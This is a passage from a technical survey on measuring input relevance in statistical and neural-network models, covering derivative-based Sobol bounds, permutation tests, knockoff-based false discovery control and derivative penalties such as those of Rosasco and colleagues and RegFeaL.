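The ordinary bound can be very loose. In the test with 20 inputs by Lamboni and colleagues, the bound on the third input's total Sobol index was 7.98, although the index can never exceed 1 and its true value was 0.165. For the 11th to 14th inputs, which hardly matter, the bounds were at most 0.014, which was still small enough to justify discarding them.

One remedy is to give slopes different weights depending on where they occur. A slope at some value of x_j shifts the outputs on one side of that value relative to those on the other. Near the end of the range almost all the data are on one side, so a steep slope there adds little variance. For an input uniform between a and b, the weighted bound is

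T_j ≤ E[½(X_j − a)(b − X_j) · (∂f/∂x_j (X))²].

The weight falls to zero at both ends. Kucherenko and Song prove this bound for the unit interval and show that it is exact when f is linear in x_j. In the eight-variable example, the bound is 0.0033 for x_7, which is the true value, and 0.141 for x_5, down from 0.197. For x_1 it is 0.267, half the earlier bound but still three times the true effect.

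Heredia, Joulin and Roustant (2024), in *On One Dimensional Weighted Poincaré Inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis*, extend the idea to heavy-tailed inputs, whose extreme values are so common that no finite C exists. For the distributions they call generalized Cauchy, a suitable weight grows in proportion to 1 + x², so slopes in the tails count for more. They also fit weights to the model by estimating the average output at each value of x_j and choosing the weight that would make the bound exact for a function of that shape. In a test with five interacting inputs and 150 sample points, this gave the only useful bound for the most influential input, because the alternatives were above 1.

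Constructing the weighted bounds requires the average output to either only rise or only fall as x_j increases. In a model of river flooding, the bounds were close for most of the influential inputs but poor for dyke height, whose effect on maintenance cost changes direction. The effect of x_1 through the term x_1² also changes direction.

Dependent inputs need a different inequality, because the distribution of x_j then changes with the values of the other inputs. *On Weighted Poincaré Inequalities for Multivariate Liouville Distributions* (Heredia, 2026) groups dependent inputs into blocks that are independent of each other and bounds the total effect of each block. In the flood model, one block contains the river's flow rate and the roughness of its bed. With 80 sample points and a normal-type dependence within blocks, the weighted bounds were tighter than the unweighted ones for every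 block. With another form of dependence, the bound for flow and roughness was loose. A block's total effect is at least as large as that of any variable in it, so a small bound shows that none of its variables matters much, but a large bound does not show which variable is responsible.

### Redrawing one input, and retraining without it

A more direct check needs no derivatives. Draw an input, replace only x_j with a fresh value from its own distribution, and compare the two outputs. Lamboni and colleagues give the formula for independent inputs:

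T_j = ½ E[(f(X) − f(X with x_j redrawn))²].

The factor of one half is there because the mean squared difference between two independent draws from a distribution is twice its variance. With a dataset, shuffling the column for x_j can provide the fresh values.

This check detects every failure described above that comes from a gap or a step. In the two-interval counterexample, a redraw lands in the other interval half the time and changes the output by 2. The mean squared change is therefore 2, and half of that is 1, which is the whole variance of the output. For the model that switches at age 40, with ages uniform between 20 and 70, the total effect is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The check also gives the right answer for both functions of a yes-or-no variable. If the two codes are equally common, the total effect is 0.25 for 3x² − 2x³ and 0 for x(1 − x).

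If T_j is exactly zero, redrawing x_j leaves the output unchanged with probability one, whether or not f is smooth. A zero estimated from a sample is weaker evidence, because a check on 1,000 applicants can miss a rule that affects one in 1,000, just as a sample of derivatives can. Redrawing also takes more computation than backpropagation, since covering all d variables requires d + 1 evaluations per sampled input. When d is large, it makes sense to rule out variables with the derivative bound first and redraw only the rest. For tree models, D_j is always zero whether or not x_j matters, so every variable has to be redrawn.

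The formula assumes that the inputs are independent. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) notes that redrawing a variable from its own distribution gives the total Sobol index when inputs are independent, but can create combinations that never occur when they are correlated.

Retraining without x_j and measuring the rise in prediction error also estimates the total effect. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) describes this as the most common method based on removing a variable. Under squared error, the best prediction without x_j is the average of the true function over x_j, given the other inputs. The added error is the variance around that average, which is T_j for the true function. This is why the rises in loss that Horel and Giesecke recorded ranked the variables differently from D_j. For x_1, x_2, x_3, x_5 and x_6, those rises match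 the exact total effects to within about 0.001.

Retraining needs a new model for every variable, and each training run adds random variation. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) points out that one can instead average the original model's output over x_j, given the other inputs. When the inputs are dependent, however, one has to estimate this conditional average.

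The two checks also concern different functions. Redrawing tests the existing model, while retraining estimates how well the remaining variables can predict the outcome. Their results differ when one input can replace another. The image classifier in *AttributionLab* relied on the shape at the edge, although the central shape would have served as well. Changing the edge shape would reveal that reliance. A new model trained without the edge shape could learn to use the central one instead, with no increase in loss. An auditor who wants to know whether a deployed model uses a variable should therefore test that model, because an equally good retrained model shows only that the variable was dispensable.

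## How large must the estimate be before a variable counts as relevant?

As in the eight-variable example, a trained network can have a small slope even in a variable that the true relation does not involve. In any finite set of noisy examples, such a variable is correlated with the noise by chance, and training turns that correlation into a slope.

Linear regression is the simplest example of this effect. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, and x_j is an irrelevant variable with variance v that is independent of the other inputs. Its fitted coefficient averages zero over repeated datasets, but the square of the coefficient averages about σ²/(nv). In the eight-variable example, with σ = 0.01, n = 100,000 and v = 1/3, that is 0.000000003. The trained network's value for the unused variable x_8 was 0.0000042, about 1,400 times larger, because a network can fit the noise in many more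 ways than a straight line can. Applying a threshold from linear regression would therefore misclassify x_8 as relevant, so networks need a different threshold.

A significance test sets the threshold using the null distribution, which describes how D̂_j would vary over repeated datasets if x_j were irrelevant. At the 5% level, D̂_j would exceed the threshold in only 5% of those datasets. How well a test works depends on its false-alarm rate, which is how often it flags an irrelevant variable, and its power, which is how often it flags a relevant one.

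### A threshold from theory

Horel and Giesecke derive the null distribution for networks with one hidden layer in four steps. Their null hypothesis is that D_j = 0 for the regression function f_0, which gives the true average outcome at each input. If f_0 is linear, this is the null hypothesis of the ordinary t-test, that the coefficient of x_j is zero.

1. Let the network grow. The number of hidden units increases with the number of examples n, so the network f_n can eventually approximate any function in a large class of smooth functions. Statisticians call this a sieve estimator.
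2. Describe the error. The difference f_n − f_0 shrinks in proportion to 1/r_n, where r_n = (n/log n)^((d+1)/(4d+2)) and d is the number of inputs. Multiplied by r_n, the error approaches a random function h*, the member of the class that best matches pure noise.
3. Take slopes. If x_j is irrelevant, f_0 has no slope in x_j, so all of the network's slope in x_j comes from the error. It follows that r_n² D̂_j approaches the average squared slope of h* in x_j.
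4. Find the value that this average exceeds 5% of the time, and divide it by r_n² to get the threshold for D̂_j.

The threshold falls slowly as the number of examples grows. With eight inputs, starting from 100,000 examples, lowering the threshold tenfold takes roughly 100 times as many examples.

No simple formula gives the distribution in step 4, so Horel and Giesecke approximate it in two ways. The series method writes h* as a sum of sine and cosine waves, which leads to

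r_n² D̂_j → B² · [Σ_i (α_ij²/d_i⁴) χ_i²] / [Σ_i (1/d_i²) χ_i²].

Here each χ_i² is the square of an independent standard normal random variable, α_ij is the factor from differentiating wave i with respect to x_j, and d_i grows with the frequency of the wave. B bounds the size of f_0 and its derivatives. A computer truncates the sums and draws 10,000 random values of the ratio.

The discretised method replaces the class of smooth functions with 500 networks that have random weights. It gives each network a random normal score whose variance equals the network's average squared output, then records the average squared slope of the highest-scoring network. Repeating this 10,000 times gives the approximate distribution.

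The noise level σ does not appear in the series formula, because multiplying the noise by a constant doesn't change which function matches it best. The scale comes from B, which nobody knows in advance. If the value chosen for B is too small, the test flags too many irrelevant variables, and if it is too large, the test misses relevant ones. Horel and Giesecke therefore add several variables of pure noise to the inputs before training, and estimate B by comparing the largest D̂ among them with the average the formula gives when B = 1.

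### How well the test works

Horel and Giesecke ran the test at the 5% level on 250 datasets from the eight-variable function. With either approximation, it flagged all seven relevant variables every time. It also flagged the irrelevant variable, x_8, in 35% of the datasets with the series method, but never with the discretised method. Horel and Giesecke suspect that the series method's approximate distribution varies less than D̂_8 does. A t-test in a linear regression always flagged x_7, the only linear term, but flagged each of x_1 to x_6 in only 5% to 10% of the datasets, hardly more often than it would flag an irrelevant variable.

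Horel and Giesecke call the discretised result perfect, but a test with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would flag x_8 in 12 or 13 of 250 datasets. The threshold was too high, which did no harm only because the problem was easy. In the network described earlier, D̂_7 was about 2,400 times D̂_8, so any threshold between them would have classified all eight variables correctly. The experiment provides little evidence about how the test performs when effects are weak or outcomes are noisy.

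In another experiment, with correlated inputs, the discretised test flagged the irrelevant variable, x_8, in one dataset out of 250. The correlated pairs were x_1 with x_2, x_4 with x_7, and x_5 with x_6. Because x_8 was independent of the other inputs, the experiment did not cover an irrelevant variable that is correlated with a relevant one.

The theory covers only networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, which are smooth steps from 0 to 1. The proof needs a bound on the complexity of the network class, and known results for deeper networks do not provide it. The theory also assumes that training gets close to the best possible fit and that the inputs have a positive density throughout a box, which excludes discrete inputs. With d inputs, f_0 must have derivatives up to order d/2 + 2, rounded down, which is order 6 for eight inputs and order 36 for 68.

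Their application, a model of 76,247 house sales in Merced County, California, has 68 inputs. All but four were significant in the test. The last sale price had the largest D̂, 1.64, while the four insignificant variables, all measures of local price changes, had values of at most 0.000044. The month of sale came third, at 1.34, although it is discrete and so falls outside the theory. With this many examples, a test can detect very small slopes, so significance is a poor measure of how much a variable matters.

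### Shuffling a column and retraining

An experiment can also produce the null distribution, without the restrictions on the network. In *Permutation-based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks*, Mandel and Barnett (2023) train a network and compute D̂_j. They then shuffle the values of x_j, which destroys any relation between x_j and the outcome, train a new network on the altered data and compute D̂_j again. They repeat this 500 times, and the p-value is the share of shuffled results that exceed the original. If it is below 0.05, the variable is significant at the 5% level.

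This works for any network whose slopes can be computed, but each variable takes 500 training runs. Testing the 68 variables in the house-price model would take 34,000 runs.

In simulations with four independent inputs and 500 examples, the false-alarm rate was between 2.4% and 5.6% for networks with one or two hidden layers. The test had slightly less power than linear regression when the effects were linear and weak. It had much more power than linear regression or a sum of smooth curves when the outcome depended on products of inputs cut off at zero.

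The method is more likely to count an irrelevant variable as relevant when the inputs are correlated. Mandel and Barnett tested an irrelevant variable among eight inputs, using correlations taken from data on concussion in teenagers. The false-alarm rate was 5% with independent inputs, 9% when the average size of the correlations was 0.13, and 32% when it was 0.60.

Linear regression again helps explain this. If the other inputs account for 75% of the variance of x_j, its fitted coefficient has four times the sampling variance it would have if x_j were independent of them. Shuffling x_j makes it independent of the other inputs, so the shuffled runs give a threshold suited to the smaller variance. If x_j is irrelevant, its real coefficient then exceeds a nominal 5% threshold about 33% of the time. Mandel and Barnett therefore recommend the test only when the inputs are nearly independent.

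### Testing many variables at once

Suppose a dataset has 784 inputs, of which 64 are relevant. A test with a false-alarm rate of exactly 5% would flag about 36 of the 720 irrelevant ones. Even if it also found all 64 relevant inputs, about 36% of the inputs it selected would be irrelevant. The false discovery rate, which is the expected share of irrelevant variables among those selected, is therefore more useful than the false-alarm rate to a biologist who has to follow up every selected gene in the laboratory.

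Song and Li (2019) use noise variables to estimate the false discovery rate in *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks*. They add as many "surrogate" inputs as there are real ones, fill them with shuffled values from the data, and train a network on all the inputs. They then repeatedly remove the inputs with the lowest scores and continue training. If 80 real inputs and 8 surrogates remain, about 8 of the real ones are probably irrelevant too, so the estimated false discovery rate is 8/80, or 10%. They stop removing inputs when the estimate falls to the target.

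Their score for each input x_j is the mean squared derivative of the loss, not of the output. With a loss of ½(y − f)², this derivative is −(y − f) · ∂f/∂x_j, so the score averages the squared slopes of f, weighting each example by its squared error. Each input gets a single score even when the network has many outputs, but all the scores would be zero if the network fitted every example perfectly.

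In four simulations with 784 inputs, 64 of them relevant, the false discovery rate was between 9.7% and 11.4%, against a target of 10%. Power varied much more. The method kept nearly all the relevant inputs when two classes differed in their means, but only 23 of 64 when the classes differed only in the spread of their values. In that case the initial network classified no better than chance, so its slopes did not reliably show which inputs to remove first.

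One of the four simulations used correlated image pixels, and its rate was 10.7%. This was a mild test because Song and Li assigned the classes at random and then shifted 64 pixels in one class, which left the unshifted pixels uncorrelated with the class. In Mandel and Barnett's simulation, the irrelevant variable was correlated with inputs that determined the outcome.

### Noise variables that keep the correlations

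Knockoffs are artificial noise variables that imitate the correlations among the real inputs. Statisticians generate a knockoff copy of each input without using the outcomes, so that swapping any input with its copy leaves the joint distribution of inputs and copies unchanged. They then train a network on both sets and subtract each copy's score from its input's score. For an irrelevant variable, this difference is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative differences therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are false discoveries.

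This procedure controls the false discovery rate for any number of examples and for any score that treats an input and its copy alike, including D̂_j. However, constructing exact copies requires knowing the input distribution. The guarantee also does not ensure power, since a method that selects no variables has a false discovery rate of zero.

*GRIP2* (Zou and Tian, 2026) compared several scores, with a target of 5%, on data about mutations that make HIV resistant to seven drugs. The table gives averages over the drugs and 50 trials, measured against a list of known resistance mutations.

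| Score | Share of known mutations found | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer weights averaged over many penalties (GRIP2) | 22.2% | 4.3% |
| Order of entry into a penalised linear regression | 19.1% | 3.7% |
| SHAP attribution scores | 7.0% | 2.9% |
| Gradient-based sensitivity (MALD) | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Weights in a network that pairs inputs with copies (DeepPINK) | 0% | 0% |

The gradient-based score stayed well below the target because it rarely selected anything. This may be due more to the network than to the use of derivatives. All the networks in this comparison had a single hidden unit, f(x) = b_0 + b·ψ(c + Σ_j a_j x_j), so the slope in x_j is a_j times a factor shared by all variables. Any average of slope sizes therefore ranks the variables by the size of their first-layer weights, a_j. GRIP2 also uses first-layer weights, but it averages them while training under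 many penalties on those weights. Its advantage probably comes from that averaging, because when inputs are strongly correlated, a single training run can settle on one of several equally good sets of variables.

Zou and Tian ran simulations with 500 inputs. The methods they compared with GRIP2 lost power as correlations between neighbouring inputs rose, most sharply above 0.6. The false discovery rate stayed within the target because the copies were exact. Zou and Tian could make only approximate copies of smartphone sensor data, and on that data the false discovery rates of DeepPINK and the linear method often exceeded the target.

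### Adding up signed slopes

*Provable FDR Control for Deep Feature Selection* (Sawaya, 2025) avoids artificial variables by using the sign of the slope. The method splits the data in half and trains a separate network on each half. For each variable, it then adds up each network's slopes over the examples in its half, without squaring them. A relevant variable should get a large sum with the same sign in both halves, while an irrelevant variable's signs agree half the time, by chance.

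Each variable's score has the smaller absolute value of its two sums, and is positive if the sums have the same sign and negative otherwise. For a cutoff u, the number of scores below −u estimates the number of false discoveries among the scores above u. The method uses the lowest cutoff at which the number of scores below −u, divided by the number above u, is no greater than the target.

The proof uses symmetry. It assumes that the outcome depends on the inputs only through a few weighted sums, and that the distribution of the data is unchanged by any rotation of the input space that leaves the weight vectors of those sums fixed, as it is for independent standard normal inputs. If the distribution of the first layer's random initial weights is also unchanged by rotation, as it is with common normal initialisations, each step of ordinary stochastic gradient descent preserves the symmetry.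 The errors in the summed slopes then have no preferred direction, so the sums for irrelevant variables are approximately normal, with mean zero and the same variance.

The argument requires a fully connected first layer, but almost any architecture can follow it, including convolutions, recurrence and attention. Training doesn't have to converge. The argument excludes discrete inputs and many kinds of correlation. It also assumes that a fixed share of the variables is relevant and produces strong enough scores, and it guarantees control of the false discovery rate only in the limit of many inputs.

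Positive and negative slopes can cancel in the signed sum, as they do in the signed mean. Suppose a network has learned x_1² exactly, and each half of the data has 800 examples with standard normal inputs. The slopes 2x_1 add up to a random number with mean zero and standard deviation 57. The sums from the two halves have opposite signs half the time, so the score for x_1 is negative in half of all runs on average. A variable with a constant slope of 0.1 gives a sum of 80 in both halves, although its D_j is only 0.01 and that of x_1 is 4. Sawaya acknowledges that symmetric effects can cancel. In the eight-variable function, only x_7 has a nonzero signed mean, so the method could reliably find only the variable that the t-test already finds. Squaring the slopes would prevent the cancellation but would also remove the signs that the method uses to count false discoveries. Knockoffs avoid this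 problem because their signs come from comparing two scores.

Sawaya's experiments avoid the difficulty because the simulated outcome includes the term (z − 2)², where z is a mean-zero weighted sum of half the inputs. The slope of this term with respect to z averages −4, whereas the slope of z² would average 0. The table gives results for 500 independent normal inputs, 250 of them relevant, with a target false discovery rate of 10%. Each cell shows the false discovery rate followed by the share of relevant variables found, averaged over 20 runs.

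| Method | 2,000 examples | 1,000 examples | 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum, multilayer network | 7.5%, 83% | 6.0%, 19% | 8.7%, 3% |
| Signed sum, convolutional network | 9.4%, 99.8% | 7.5%, 55% | 8.7%, 6% |
| Signed sum, recurrent network | 10.1%, 100% | 7.2%, 64% | 4.7%, 4% |
| DeepLINK (learned knockoffs) | 8.9%, 99.9% | 6.5%, 47% | 1.9%, 0.3% |
| Neural Gaussian Mirror (inputs with added noise) | 8.6%, 85% | 13.1%, 66% | 24.2%, 38% |

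The signed sum stayed close to the target at every sample size, but with 500 examples it identified almost no variables, partly because splitting the data leaves each network only half the examples to train on.

### Averaging second derivatives

The slopes of x_1² cancel, but its second derivative is 2 everywhere. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks*, use averaged second derivatives to select variables, and they estimate them without training a network. For independent standard normal inputs, integrating by parts twice gives Stein's formula:

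E[Y(X_j² − 1)] = E[∂²f_0/∂x_j² (X)].

The left side can be estimated from the data alone. For Y = X_1² it is E[X_1⁴] − E[X_1²] = 3 − 1 = 2, which matches the second derivative of X_1². A similar formula, E[Y X_j X_k], gives the average mixed derivative for each pair of variables. Du and colleagues put all these averages into a matrix, compute its leading eigenvectors and keep the variables with large entries in those eigenvectors.

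The method misses purely linear effects. The average second derivative of Y = 0.1X_7 is zero, so the method misses X_7, the only variable in the eight-variable function that the signed sum can detect. Second derivatives can also cancel when the effect is nonlinear. For example, the second derivative of x³ is 6x, which averages to zero over inputs symmetric about zero. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the averaged second derivatives are nonzero in every direction that matters.

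The number of examples must grow with the square of the number of inputs. When there are too many inputs to make this practical, Du and colleagues first discard the inputs with small values of E[Y(X_j² − 1)], which reduces the number of examples needed to roughly the number of relevant variables times the logarithm of the number of inputs. But this first step ignores mixed derivatives. The product x_2x_3 has a second derivative of zero in each variable, so the step could discard both, even though they would show up in the full matrix.

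In simulations with five relevant variables, the new method generally needed fewer examples than two methods that select inputs while training a network. All the test functions contained strongly curved terms such as z² and z⁴, which suit the new method. The methods agreed much less on real data. Du and colleagues used the new method to select 24 of 377 genetic variants as related to cognitive scores in 755 participants in an Alzheimer's study. The two network methods also selected 24 variants each, but each shared only two with the new method.

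## How can a derivative penalty make training drop unneeded inputs?

A significance test decides which variables matter after a network has been through training. Another approach is to change the training itself, so that a variable keeps a nonzero slope only if it lowers the prediction error by more than a set cost. Rosasco and colleagues do this by adding a penalty to the training error, proportional to

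Σ_j √D̂_j,

the sum over all variables of the square root of the data-point estimate. Since √D̂_j is the typical slope in x_j, the penalty is the total of the typical slopes.

### Why the penalty uses a square root

An example with two variables and two data points has four slopes, and in this one two equal 1 and two equal 0. If both nonzero slopes belong to x_1, then D̂_1 = 1 and D̂_2 = 0, so the penalty is 1. If x_1 has slope 1 at one point and x_2 has slope 1 at the other, both estimates are ½ and the penalty is 2 × √½, or about 1.41. The penalty is therefore lower when the function varies with only one variable.

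Rosasco and colleagues discuss three other derivative penalties, and none of them has this property.

| Position of the two slopes of 1 | Σ √D̂_j | Σ D̂_j | Sum of mean absolute slopes | Mean length of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 at both points | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x_1 at one point, x_2 at the other | 1.41 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x_1 and x_2 at the same point | 1.41 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |

Penalizing the plain sum of squares makes a function smoother, but the sum is the same in all three rows. Penalizing the sum of mean absolute slopes can push individual slopes to zero, regardless of which variable they belong to. The mean length of the gradient is lowest when all the change happens at a few points, whichever variables are involved.

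The square root also allows slopes to reach exactly zero. For a linear function, √D̂_j is the absolute value of the weight w_j, so the penalty is the same as in the lasso, a standard method for selecting variables in linear regression. If there is one standardised input, and ordinary least squares gives it the weight a, the lasso minimises (w − a)² + τ|w|, apart from a constant, where τ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is a moved towards zero by τ/2, or exactly 0 if a is within τ/2 of zero. With τ = 0.4, a weight of 0.1 becomes 0 and a weight of 1 becomes 0.8. A squared penalty, τw², instead gives a/(1 + τ), which is zero only if a is zero, however large τ is. With the same τ, the two weights become 0.07 and 0.71.

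The drop from 1 to 0.8 is an unwanted side effect, because it understates the influence of a variable that matters. In their experiments, Rosasco and colleagues therefore use the penalty only to select variables, then fit a new model to those variables without the penalty.

### The full objective

The method minimises

(1/n) Σ_i (y_i − f(x^(i)))² + τ (Σ_j √D̂_j + ν‖f‖²)

over functions f in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. Such a space is built from a kernel k(x, x′), a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The Gaussian kernel, for example, is exp(−|x − x′|²/2γ²), where γ is a chosen width. The functions in the space are weighted sums of kernels centred at different points, together with the limits of such sums. The norm ‖f‖ is larger for functions that take large values or change quickly.

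The norm is needed because the derivative penalty acts only at the training points, and f could be flat at all of them yet vary in between. Rosasco and colleagues illustrate this with 20 examples of the relation y = x_1² plus noise, in which a second input, x_2, stays very close to 0. With ν = 0 the method selected both inputs, and with ν = 10 it selected only x_1. Both fits predicted well where there were data, so no one could have detected the mistake from prediction error alone.

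A kernel space usually has infinitely many dimensions, but the solution always has the form

f(x) = (1/n) Σ_i α_i k(x^(i), x) + (1/n) Σ_i Σ_j β_ij ∂_j k(x^(i), x),

where ∂_j k is the derivative of the kernel with respect to the j-th coordinate of its first argument. This is because the value of f at a training point is the inner product of f with the kernel centred there, and the slope of f in x_j is the inner product with ∂_j k. Any part of f that is perpendicular to all these functions changes no value or slope at the training points. It only increases the norm, so the best f has no such part.

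That leaves n + nd coefficients, or 2,100 for 100 examples with 20 variables. The algorithm also needs an nd × nd matrix. With 10,000 examples and 100 variables, this matrix would have 10¹² entries and take up 8 terabytes. Rosasco and colleagues name memory as the main limit on their method.

Ordinary gradient descent does not suit the objective, because √D̂_j has a kink at zero. Their algorithm instead repeats two steps:

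1. Take a gradient step on the squared error and the norm, ignoring the derivative penalty.
2. Find a function that is close to the result but has a smaller derivative penalty.

In the linear example, step 2 simply moves each weight towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping if it reaches zero. In a kernel space, the slopes in different variables share the same coefficients, so an inner loop has to approximate the result. This leaves the computed slopes of dropped variables small but not exactly zero, so a separate rule uses quantities from the inner loop to identify which slopes would be zero in the exact solution.

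*Structured nonlinear variable selection* avoids the inner loop by keeping a separate copy of the slopes at the training points. The algorithm alternates between solving a linear system for the coefficients, shrinking the copied slopes of each variable towards zero, and adjusting a third set of numbers that makes the copy agree with the true slopes. Every step has an exact formula, and the copy shows directly which variables have dropped out. The same algorithm handles two variants of the penalty. One keeps or drops whole groups of related variables together. The other adds Σ D̂_j to the penalty, a change that improves selection among highly correlated inputs in linear models.

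### What the theory guarantees

Rosasco and colleagues prove that if τ shrinks to zero more slowly than 1/√n as the number of examples n grows, the prediction error approaches the lowest that any function in the kernel space can achieve. With the Gaussian kernel, this lowest error equals the error of the true regression function.

If τ shrinks more slowly than n^(−1/4), the probability that the method selects every relevant variable approaches 1, though it may also select irrelevant ones. The summary near the start of the paper wrongly states that every selected variable is relevant. This contradicts the theorem, its proof and the closing discussion.

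In the proof, the fitted function approaches the best function in the kernel space, so each D̂_j approaches the true D_j. If D_j is positive, D̂_j must eventually be positive as well, so the method is guaranteed to eventually keep the variable. If D_j is zero, D̂_j approaches zero but may never reach it. The method drops a variable only when D̂_j is exactly zero, so it isn't guaranteed to drop this one.

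The theorem guarantees only that the method keeps the relevant variables, so a method that kept every variable would also satisfy it. Rosasco and colleagues call their method a "safe filter" and leave to future work the harder task of proving that irrelevant variables drop out. The evidence that the penalty removes any variables comes from experiments.

### How well the kernel method selects variables

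In one experiment, 2 of 20 inputs were relevant. The outcome was (1/π) r² exp(−r²) plus noise, where r² = x_1² + x_2², so a plot against x_1 and x_2 shows a ring-shaped ridge around the origin. With 100 training examples and another 100 for choosing τ, only the derivative penalty recovered the ring. Several competing methods were additive models, which sum separate functions of single variables and cannot represent a ring. The competing methods also used polynomial kernels, while the derivative method used a Gaussian one, so the choice of kernel probably explains some of the difference.

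Simpler methods did better than the derivative penalty on simpler relations. An additive model did better when the outcome was the sum of the squares of 4 of the 40 inputs, and a lasso applied to a list of all the monomials, such as x_1x_2 and x_1², did better when it was the sum of all products of pairs among 4 inputs. The lasso's performance declined as more monomials entered the true relation, even with the number of relevant variables fixed at three. The derivative penalty's performance did not decline, because the penalty depends on how many variables the function uses and not on how many terms it takes to write the function down.

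The number of examples needed also depended more on the number of relevant variables (2 to 6) than on the total number (10 to 40). This is encouraging for problems where only a few of many inputs matter, although 40 inputs is small by current standards.

Rosasco and colleagues then tested the method on seven real datasets with 5 to 32 inputs, including Boston house prices and breast cancer records. They trained on 150 examples, or 60 for breast cancer. The method predicted better than the other selection methods on several datasets. It usually predicted about as well as kernel regression on all the inputs, while often using fewer of them. On stock prices it kept nearly every input. Nobody knows which inputs are relevant in these datasets, so the results show only that some inputs weren't needed for prediction.

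### Three objections

Follain and Bach argue that kernel spaces are the wrong setting for this penalty, because a function of a single variable does not belong to the space. This is true for the Gaussian kernel, because the square of every function in its space has a finite integral over all possible inputs. A nonzero function of x_1 alone takes the same values for every x_2, so the integral of its square is infinite. Restricting the inputs to a box does not help, because a function in the Gaussian kernel's space that ignored x_2 inside the box would ignore it everywhere.

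Every nonzero function in the Gaussian space therefore depends on every variable, even if D̂_j is exactly zero at the training points. This has a limited effect in practice because functions in the space can be arbitrarily close to flat in x_2 over a bounded region, which is why the experiment with the ring could succeed. The second fit also receives only the selected variables, so the final model cannot depend on the others. The problem does not arise with the polynomial kernels that Rosasco and colleagues used elsewhere, because their spaces contain functions of x_1 alone, such as x_1 and x_1². In a test with the outcome x_1x_2 and 20 inputs, selection improved steadily with more data for polynomials of degree 2 to 6. Only degree 1 did no better than chance, because a linear function cannot represent a product.

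Follain and Bach also object that the norm adds a parameter, ν. In a test with ν between 0.1 and 20, small values gave poor results, but moderate changes made little difference once ν was at least 1. Their proposed alternative also has two parameters to tune.

Their remaining objection is that the penalty uses derivatives only at the data points. This is a real weakness because only the norm restrains f elsewhere, as the experiment with ν = 0 showed.

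### Penalising polynomial coefficients

Follain and Bach's alternative, RegFeaL, penalises the coefficients of f instead of its slopes at particular points. It writes f as a sum of Hermite polynomials, the first of which are

h_0(x) = 1, h_1(x) = x, h_2(x) = (x² − 1)/√2.

Under a standard normal distribution, the square of each normalized Hermite polynomial h_k averages to 1, and the product of any two different ones averages to 0. For several variables, RegFeaL multiplies one polynomial per variable, with degrees α = (α_1, …, α_d), and writes f as a sum of these products with coefficients c(α). For example, x_1x_2 is h_1(x_1)h_1(x_2), and x_1² is 1 + √2 h_2(x_1).

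A function ignores x_j exactly when every product that contains x_j has a coefficient of zero. The derivative of h_k is √k h_(k−1), so for standard normal inputs

D_j = Σ_α α_j c(α)².

For x_1², the only term that contributes to D_1 has degree 2 and coefficient √2, so D_1 = 2 × 2 = 4, as found earlier.

Using this D_j directly would still allow very wiggly functions. Follain and Bach therefore divide each term by ρ^|α|, where |α| is the total degree of the product and ρ is between 0 and 1:

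S_j = Σ_α α_j c(α)²/ρ^|α|.

With ρ = 0.5, a term of degree 6 counts 64 times as much as it does in D_j. The penalty is proportional to Σ_j S_j^(r/2). Setting r = 1 gives a sum of square roots, as in the kernel method, and makes the problem convex when the loss is convex. In practice, Follain and Bach set r = 0.33, which shrinks large effects less, but the algorithm may then stop at only a local optimum.

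The algorithm gives each variable a weight and alternates between two updates:

1. With the weights fixed, fit the coefficients by least squares with a squared penalty, which has an exact solution. Products of high degree, or containing variables with small weights, receive a larger penalty.
2. With the coefficients fixed, compute each S_j and set the new weights from the shares S_j^(r/2)/Σ_k S_k^(r/2).

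A variable that contributed little gets a smaller weight, so its penalty is larger in the next round. The process usually settles in fewer than 10 rounds. There are infinitely many products, so the software uses a random sample of them. It then selects the variables whose share is at least 1/d, the share that each of the d variables had at the start.

Because the penalty applies to coefficients, S_j = 0 means that f does not depend on x_j at any input, including those far from the data. But the weights only approach zero, so choosing which variables to drop still requires a threshold.

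Follain and Bach tested selection on the outcome sin(2x_1) + sin(2x_2) plus noise, with 10 or 40 inputs. RegFeaL, refitted on the selected variables, predicted well in both cases without many examples. Regression on the same polynomials without the selection penalty failed with 40 inputs. A third method, MAVE, needed more examples, but it solves a harder problem because it searches for arbitrary weighted sums of inputs. The experiments did not include the method of Rosasco and colleagues, so they do not show whether using coefficients instead of slopes improves selection.

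The theory covers prediction only for r = 1, and it doesn't cover selection. The bound on the excess error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but it contains a factor of about (1 − ρ)^(−d/2). With ρ = 0.5, going from d = 10 to d = 40 inputs multiplies that factor by about 33,000. The method did much better in the experiment than the bound implies, so the bound is probably very loose.

### Derivative penalties in neural networks

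A neural network has a fixed number of weights, so it avoids the kernel method's memory problem, but the penalty needs a second backward pass. The first pass computes the slopes, which depend on the weights. The second differentiates the penalty with respect to the weights, so that training can adjust them to make the slopes smaller. Drucker and Le Cun did this in 1992, penalising the slopes in all inputs to improve accuracy on new data.

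The grouped penalty loses some of its effect when training uses small batches, as is usual for networks. With a batch of one example, √D̂_j is the absolute slope at that example. Averaged over many batches, the penalty becomes the sum of mean absolute slopes, which can be the same whether the function uses one variable or two. Ordinary gradient steps also tend to jump back and forth across zero without landing on it.

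If someone already knows which input the model should not use, grouping is unnecessary. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add to a classifier's loss the term

λ Σ_i Σ_j (A_ij · ∂/∂x_j Σ_k log p_k(x^(i)))²,

where p_k is the predicted probability of class k. A_ij is 1 if input j should not matter for example i, and 0 otherwise.

Penalising the slope of the summed log probabilities, rather than the slope of a probability itself, keeps the penalty effective when the model is confident. Suppose a two-class model relies entirely on one input, and gives class 1 a probability p of 0.1% when the input is −1 and 99.9% when it is 1. If the score behind p is 6.9 times the input, the curve of p is almost flat at both values, with a slope of only 0.007, so penalising that slope would have little effect. The slope of the summed log probabilities is (1 − 2p) times the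 slope of the score, or about 6.9 in size at both values. However, it is zero at p = 0.5, where the input has the most influence on the decision. With three or more classes, the sum can even stay constant while the probabilities change.

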